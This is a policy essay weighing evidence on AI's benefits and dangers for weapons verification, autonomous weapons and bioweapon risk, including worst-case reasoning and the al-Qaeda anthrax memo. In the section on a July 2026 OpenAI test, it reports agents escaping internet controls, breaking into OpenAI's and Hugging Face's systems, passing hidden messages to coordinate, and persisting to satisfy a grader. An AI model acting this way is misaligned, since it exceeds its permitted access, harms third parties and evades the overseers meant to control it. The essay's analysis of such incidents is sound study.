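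Daley considers limits on AI itself, using an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain size. He mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis detects more violations, but it also lets the other side infer more secrets from the same data. If governments respond by sharing less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand further checks.

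The argument also applies to AI used for verification. A drug company might hand over its orders and genetic sequences to a system that could only search for known pathogens. It would be more reluctant if the system could also work out which vaccine the company planned to launch. Governments with secret but legal biodefence research would have the same worry. A more capable system could therefore receive less data and detect less.

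### The claim that autonomy spares civilians

In 2018, the United States submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that these talks will continue for two more years. The US paper's examples included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, and robots that reduce soldiers' need to fire immediately in self-defence. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. For example, a landmine that switches itself off after a month needs only a simple mechanism, so its success would not be evidence for a drone that chooses its own targets.

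Even simple mechanisms can fail more often in war than in tests. Israel's M85 bomblets were designed to destroy themselves if they did not explode on impact, and tests suggested that only about 1% would fail. Researchers who examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war put the failure rate closer to 10%.

Critics of the language of precision object that a precise weapon hits whatever its operator aims at, and the operator may choose the wrong target. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul hit the intended car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because US forces had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber. More accurate guidance would not have saved anyone, but better identification might have, so the case supports both the objection and part of the American argument. According to AP, the International Committee of the Red Cross makes a different criticism,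 that autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable", unlike a bullet on a known path.

Older automated systems provide some field evidence both for and against relying on machines. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003, a Patriot air defence system wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The Patriot's crew trusted the machine and fired, killing two airmen. Neither case shows whether relying on people or machines kills fewer people overall, because that would require counting the times when each was right.

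Armies could produce better evidence by comparing civilian deaths in similar operations with and without a given system. They would have to count total deaths as well as deaths per strike, because if autonomy halved the civilian deaths in each strike but made strikes so cheap that an army carried out three times as many, total civilian deaths would rise by half. So far there are few strikes by fully autonomous weapons to compare. Activists told AP that drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, but that armies have not yet used such weapons widely.

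### The case for acting early

Shaw, Herzog and Potter want to act on AI's dangers without waiting for field evidence. They propose "anticipatory arms control", which means seeking restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are already militarised or hard to restrict. They argue that there is far less room for limits once a company has released a capability or nuclear planners have adopted it. Existing agreements are also in poor shape. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that year failed to agree on a final document, after negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft.

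In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 people from governments, AI companies, laboratories and universities at Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA at the 1975 Asilomar conference. The organisers of the 2026 meeting later published seven principles, one of which is that AI developers must help anticipate risks. Shaw and colleagues think most of the danger lies between human extinction and the "bomb in a cave", their phrase for a weak group that uses AI to overcome its lack of materials and organisation.

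The ban on blinding lasers supports the case for acting early, since governments agreed to it before any army depended on the weapon. The history of predictions about biology counts against it, because governments that acted on each one would have prepared repeatedly for a wave of attacks that never came. The harm from acting on a wrong prediction depends on the measure. Requiring a company to test a model before release is far less burdensome than banning the model, and a government can drop the requirement later. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) doubts that diplomacy can succeed even when the danger is accepted, and considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The event's organisers acknowledge that the people who came were already convinced that AI would shape global security.

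The argument for acting early is that some harms are irreversible, so weaker evidence of danger is enough. That does not justify accepting equally weak evidence of benefits. A government that spends a year testing a verification tool may miss a real violation in the meantime, but it can still adopt the tool afterwards. If it relies on the tool without testing it, it may miss the violation anyway and may also stop looking for it by other means. One of the seven principles, in the short form that Shaw and colleagues give, is that AI monitoring should be "responsible and ethical", with no requirement that it be accurate.

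### What a fair comparison would require

Claims about AI's dangers were once as loosely supported as Trump's proposal. Critics have since demanded better evidence, and Hong and colleagues have run their laboratory trial with novices. The American promises about biological verification and autonomous weapons came with no comparable trial.

Officials therefore have better evidence for the danger than for the benefit when they read a balanced-sounding statement such as "AI could help terrorists make a virus and help inspectors catch them". A trial has tested the first claim, though imprecisely, but there is no numerical estimate for the second. The benefit may still be large, so assuming it is zero would be as wrong as assuming it cancels the danger.

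Even if AI's security benefits and dangers were both measured well, they might not cancel out, because they depend on different people. An attacker can use AI without anyone's permission, but a verification system needs data from governments, and any government that refuses leaves a gap. A safety official in a country that has adopted the new tools may reasonably be more optimistic than one in a country that hasn't.

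The benefit should be easier to test than the danger, because nobody has to handle a pathogen or teach a novice anything harmful. Organisers could take real trade and research records, remove companies' secrets, and have specialists hide traces of ten invented weapons programmes in them as well as they can. Some teams of analysts would search with AI and others with their usual tools, and the organisers would count both the programmes found and the innocent laboratories accused. The specialists might hide things differently from a real government, so success would not prove that AI could catch one. But if the teams with AI found eight of the ten programmes and the others found three, with similar numbers of false accusations, inspectors would have a good reason to want AI.

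## How much weight should weapons policy give to scenarios that cannot be ruled out?

Nobody can test how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, but governments still have to decide how much money and attention to give it. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that Washington gives such catastrophes far too much of both. Arnold has spent 15 years working on American compliance with arms control agreements, and Mauroni 40 on military defence against chemical and biological weapons. They object that imagined AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare and Russia uses chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine.

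### Lost experts and imagined weapons

Arnold and Mauroni describe a long loss of expertise in the US government. Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation programmes in 2013, and the Pentagon folded an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019. Annual conferences that brought policy and technical staff together declined after 2018, and organisers cancelled them after 2023. The Trump administration has since shrunk or abolished offices that dealt with these weapons in the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence community. The Air Force closed a small research centre on deterrence in 2025 to save money.

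The list is good evidence that officials have fewer specialists to consult, although some staff may have moved to other offices. It is much weaker evidence that AI scenarios pushed the specialists out. Several of the losses came before ChatGPT existed, and the later closures were part of a general downsizing of the federal government. Arnold and Mauroni mostly describe the opposite sequence, in which experts leave first and speculation fills the gap. If they are right, the specialists would not come back just because AI companies stopped talking about bioweapons.

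They also report that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, despite the alarm over Iraq and Syria. This suggests that alarm of any kind does little to raise the budget. They argue that officials now spread the same money over more potential weapons, which weakens the armed forces' defences against the weapons that exist. That could well be happening, but they give no figure for how much money has moved. Their argument would be supported if spending on masks and detectors had fallen as spending on defences against AI-designed pathogens rose. Their example of misdirected money is unrelated to AI: officials use the word "biothreat" loosely, which lets them spend defence funds on natural disease outbreaks.

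Arnold and Mauroni accept that worries about AI and biology "may be valid", but ask that these worries not replace existing threats until a threat assessment goes beyond a proof of concept. This is reasonable, but they don't say how likely a scenario must be to count as plausible. Without such a standard, two analysts can agree that policy should ignore implausible scenarios and still disagree about which ones are implausible.

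### Reasoning from possibility and from probability

The sociologist Lee Clarke defends taking worst cases seriously. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) describes worst-case thinking, which he also calls possibilistic thinking, as reasoning that emphasises consequences over probabilities. He wants it to balance probabilistic thinking, not replace it. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, published by University of Chicago Press, he gives the example of airline passengers, who fly because crashes are very rare but also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the probability and the consequences.

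His best argument, which he explains in a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, is that large disasters are too few to form a meaningful statistical distribution, so nobody can calculate their odds as an insurer calculates the odds of a car crash. Some of his examples are less helpful because they involve risks that people could estimate, and nobody has comparable knowledge about an engineered pandemic. He compares worst-case thinking to buying life insurance, but insurers can price a policy because they know how many people die at each age. He also cites Hurricane Katrina, which he calls "predictable and predicted". Engineers had told officials about the probability of such a disaster in New Orleans, and the officials who ignored the danger were neglecting that probability.

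The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries about the opposite mistake in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. For example, someone might sensibly pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900, but should not pay that much if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

Experiments support him. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people would pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water even when the risk was ten times higher. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. Defence analysts may do better, since they have more training and time than people answering such questions. But Sunstein and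 Zeckhauser think governments make the same mistake, partly because they respond to public pressure.

Probability neglect can also make people complacent. Sunstein notes that some people treat a small risk as zero, and that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. In a later article, *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests reminding people of times when things did go wrong, so that they protect themselves.

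He also makes an exception for situations in which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, he says, it may be sensible to follow the maximin principle and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The principle seems to suit engineered pandemics, but it is hard to apply because acting against a threat has a worst case too. Before the Iraq war, American leaders dwelt on what Saddam Hussein might do with weapons of mass destruction and gave much less thought to the worst that could follow an invasion. The invaders did not find the stockpiles that officials had described.

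*Worst-Case Thinking* (Schneier on Security, 2010), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, warns that imagining the worst can lead to "hasty and dangerous acts". People who believe they cannot wait for proof act as though an attack were about to begin. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. That gives the threat 100 times the weight its probability justifies.

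### Two threats and one unknown number

The figures in this table are illustrative. The documented threat resembles something that has happened before, and the speculative one is an AI-assisted pandemic.

| Threat | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | 1 in 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Speculative, higher estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
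| Speculative, break-even estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| Speculative, lower estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million | 10 |

The speculative threat is ten times as serious as the documented one if the higher estimate is right, and a tenth as serious if the lower one is. Under either estimate, the event almost certainly won't happen next year, and nobody can measure which estimate is closer to the truth. Nobody has killed 10 million people with a biological weapon in the 80 years since the Second World War, but even if the yearly chance were 3.7%, there would be about a 5% chance of going 80 years without such an attack. The historical record therefore can't distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Experts can't settle the question either, because those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave estimates for human-caused epidemics that were even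 further apart than those in the table.

Thinking that a scenario is probably exaggerated is a poor reason to give it no weight. Suppose an official gives the higher estimate a 10% chance of being right and the lower estimate a 90% chance. The expected toll is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10, or 109 deaths a year, slightly more than for the documented threat.

Multiplying deaths by probability rewards whoever imagines the largest disaster. If a writer describes an attack that would kill a billion people and persuades officials that its chance is 1 in a million each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. People can invent any number of such scenarios. Before spending much on one, officials can ask for a credible path from present conditions to the harm, with stages that specialists can check. An engineered pandemic has such stages, some of which researchers have begun to test, but many stories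 about superintelligence lack them.

Expected deaths also don't show where money would save the most lives. If $50 million spent on masks and detectors prevented a fifth of the deaths from the documented threat, it would save 20 lives a year on average. If the same sum cut the speculative risk by 1%, it would save 10 lives a year on the higher estimate and 0.1 on the lower. The money would then be better spent on the documented threat, even if the speculative one caused ten times as many expected deaths. If the $50 million cut the speculative risk by 5%, it would save 50 lives a year on the higher estimate and 0.5 on the lower, so the better choice would depend on which estimate was used.

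### The al-Qaeda memo

Exaggerated warnings could also make an attack more likely by giving someone the idea. The usual evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons, dangerous as they were, only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by often voicing the fear that such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get.

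Some analysts think Zawahiri meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. But Zawahiri didn't name anyone, and the Combating Terrorism Center article describes Cohen only as a possible source.

The message is good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders noticed American warnings and thought the warnings had influenced them, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored biological weapons without them. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which made news worldwide. American warnings also cannot explain al-Qaeda's wider ambitions. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group paid $1.5 million for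 uranium in Sudan in the 1990s.

Zawahiri's wording suggests that the part of the warnings that mattered was the claim that anthrax was easy to make. Officials could not speak honestly about anthrax without revealing that it is dangerous, but they had exaggerated how easy it was to make. Zawahiri's own programme showed that it was harder than they claimed. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the Pakistani microbiologist he recruited could not obtain a strain that causes disease. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A second recruit took over the work at a laboratory in Kandahar, which al-Qaeda abandoned when American forces arrived in 2001.

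Officials need public support for vaccines and disease surveillance, and they can ask for it without claiming that any determined amateur could start an epidemic. Similarly, an AI company that says its model "could help a novice make a bioweapon" is informing potential attackers as well as regulators. It could add that the novices in the largest trial so far mostly failed at far easier work.

Harmouch would consider this too relaxed. She thinks al-Qaeda has failed to carry out such an attack mainly because the United States and its allies broke up its laboratories and killed or captured its specialists, and she argues that this pressure has weakened since American troops left Afghanistan. In 2023, the group's de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, wrote that only weapons of mass destruction could deter its enemies. Her evidence that al-Qaeda still wants such weapons is strong, but her claim that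 modestly trained people can now design pathogens with ordinary equipment is much weaker. Al-Qaeda's ambition may also have kept it from using the crude weapons it could have made. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, Zawahiri cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway because he wanted "something better".

### The cost of complacency

People who dismiss alarming scenarios also make serious mistakes. For example, a government that had relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2025 would have started preparing at least five years late for AI that could match top virologists on a test.

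In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, its agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human told them to do this, and many people had regarded such an event as hypothetical. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages and divided up the work. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

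Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were, so they repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. The agents soon found new ways out. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. If OpenAI had considered such an attack likely, it would probably have stopped the tests in May.

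Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that observers consider this the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. How well the term fits depends on its definition. A UN scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI plainly failed to direct or constrain its agents for several weeks, but once it understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked away the model that had done most of the damage. It had lost control mainly because it did not know what its agents were doing. A system that resisted after people noticed would be much more serious.

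The agents also had the narrow goal of passing a test, and OpenAI had given them many tasks that none of its models had ever solved. According to the company, most of the agents already had the answers they needed and kept attacking because they had wrongly concluded that the automatic marker would reject those answers. Their persistence is frightening, but it is not evidence that they had a long-term plan or were trying to hurt anyone.

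Critics blame the company more than its models. They attribute such incidents to security lapses, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI saw the attack the same way at first, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. Both explanations can be true. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but every organisation has security lapses, and agents that constantly search for them will find more than agents that don't.

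### What the incident does and does not show about weapons

The hack should raise estimates of the chance that AI agents will cause harm through computer networks without being instructed to. It should also make officials more cautious about promises that a company can contain its most capable models. Those promises matter to weapons policy because companies rely on similar controls to keep dangerous biological advice from the public.

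The hack is very weak evidence about whether AI can help anyone make a weapon of mass destruction. The agents worked entirely in software, where they could try an attack, fail and try again within minutes. Someone growing a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and each failure may set the work back by weeks. The hack would have been about as likely whether or not AI could help a novice do that work, so it should hardly change estimates of that ability.

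The July attack on Hugging Face weakens a common assumption in threat assessments, that serious harm requires a hostile actor. None of the people involved wanted to attack the company. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be an AI agent that ordered dangerous DNA or ran a hazardous experiment while pursuing a harmless goal. No such case has come to light, and Booth notes that even the immediate damage from the July attack was limited.

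Supporters of worst-case thinking can fairly say that events called science fiction sometimes happen. Sceptics can answer that many others didn't, including the waves of biological attacks that experts predicted after each advance in genetics. When one such scenario comes true, it shows that "it has never happened" is a weak argument, but we can't infer from it which of the remaining scenarios will happen.

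A recent vivid event can also distort judgement, as Sunstein would expect. When computer failures hit several large organisations in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might have caused them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Mullin was 98% sure they were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the failures to ordinary causes such as a router installation and a software bug.

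### Practical remedies

Analysts can reduce both kinds of error by writing down their assumptions. Arnold and Mauroni want officials to stress-test every major assumption in a nightmare scenario, particularly new ones that no real incident supports. Someone who claims that AI will let a small group cause a pandemic should have to say where the group gets its materials and how many failures it can withstand. Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny. For example, the claim that terrorists won't master laboratory work assumes that AI models will remain bad at teaching it. A review that questions only the frightening assumptions will produce estimates that are too low.

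Estimating intent separately from capability would also help. In 1999, al-Qaeda strongly wanted to kill large numbers of people but had very little ability to do it with germs, while OpenAI's agents had considerable ability and no such intent. A single "threat level" for each would hide this difference, even though the two cases call for almost entirely different responses. Analysts also need records of what violent groups have tried. The University of Maryland has a database of such records for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024, and the team can no longer maintain it. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that technology companies pay for it instead. That would be cheap, but a company that funds research on the danger of its own products has an interest in the result. Past records are also a poor guide to groups that are still unknown.

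A range expresses uncertainty more honestly than a single number, but a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million gives a minister little guidance, and politicians can quote whichever end suits them. It helps to add the figure at which the decision would change. In the table above, this is 1 in 100,000 if the two threats cost the same to reduce. Experts can then debate whether the risk is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating the risk exactly.

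Before the next laboratory trial with novices, some people who fear AI-enabled weapons and some who doubt the danger could also write down which results would change their estimates, and by how much. The people now arguing about the last large trial did not do this beforehand, so both sides can cite it. Forecasts should be testable too. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could, within 6 to 12 months, be "capable of taking over the entire internet". That forecast has a clear deadline, but if no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, he could still say that one was capable of it. A prediction about how agents will perform on a simulated network would be easier to check.

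A trial can measure skill, but no ethical experiment can measure how many people want to cause a pandemic. Some of the people who fear AI most also expect the decisive evidence to come too late to use, though they could still agree on tests of the earlier steps in their argument.

Governments can act before this dispute is settled if they choose measures that are useful whether or not AI adds to the danger. Harmouch, who thinks the threat is growing, wants worldwide standards for screening DNA orders, early warning indicators of terrorist groups' weapons programmes, and efforts to disrupt their purchasing. Someone who thinks AI adds nothing to the danger could support all of these, because al-Qaeda was trying to buy pathogens long before chatbots existed.

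Such measures do not remove the need to think about probability. Suppose, using the same illustrative figures, that a broad measure cuts both threats by 10%, while a specialised one cuts the speculative threat by 30% and leaves the other unchanged. The broad measure saves 110 lives a year on the higher estimate of the speculative risk and 11 on the lower, while the specialised one saves 300 on the higher and 3 on the lower. The broad measure is the safer choice, but anyone who puts the speculative risk above 1 in 200,000 should prefer the specialised one if the two cost the same.

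Broad measures can also divert money from weapons defence. Disease surveillance helps against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, so it is easy to justify under almost any assumptions about AI. But Arnold and Mauroni object to the Pentagon spending chemical and biological defence money on natural disease, because soldiers facing chloropicrin need masks and detectors. A health ministry could pay for the surveillance and leave the defence budget for that equipment.
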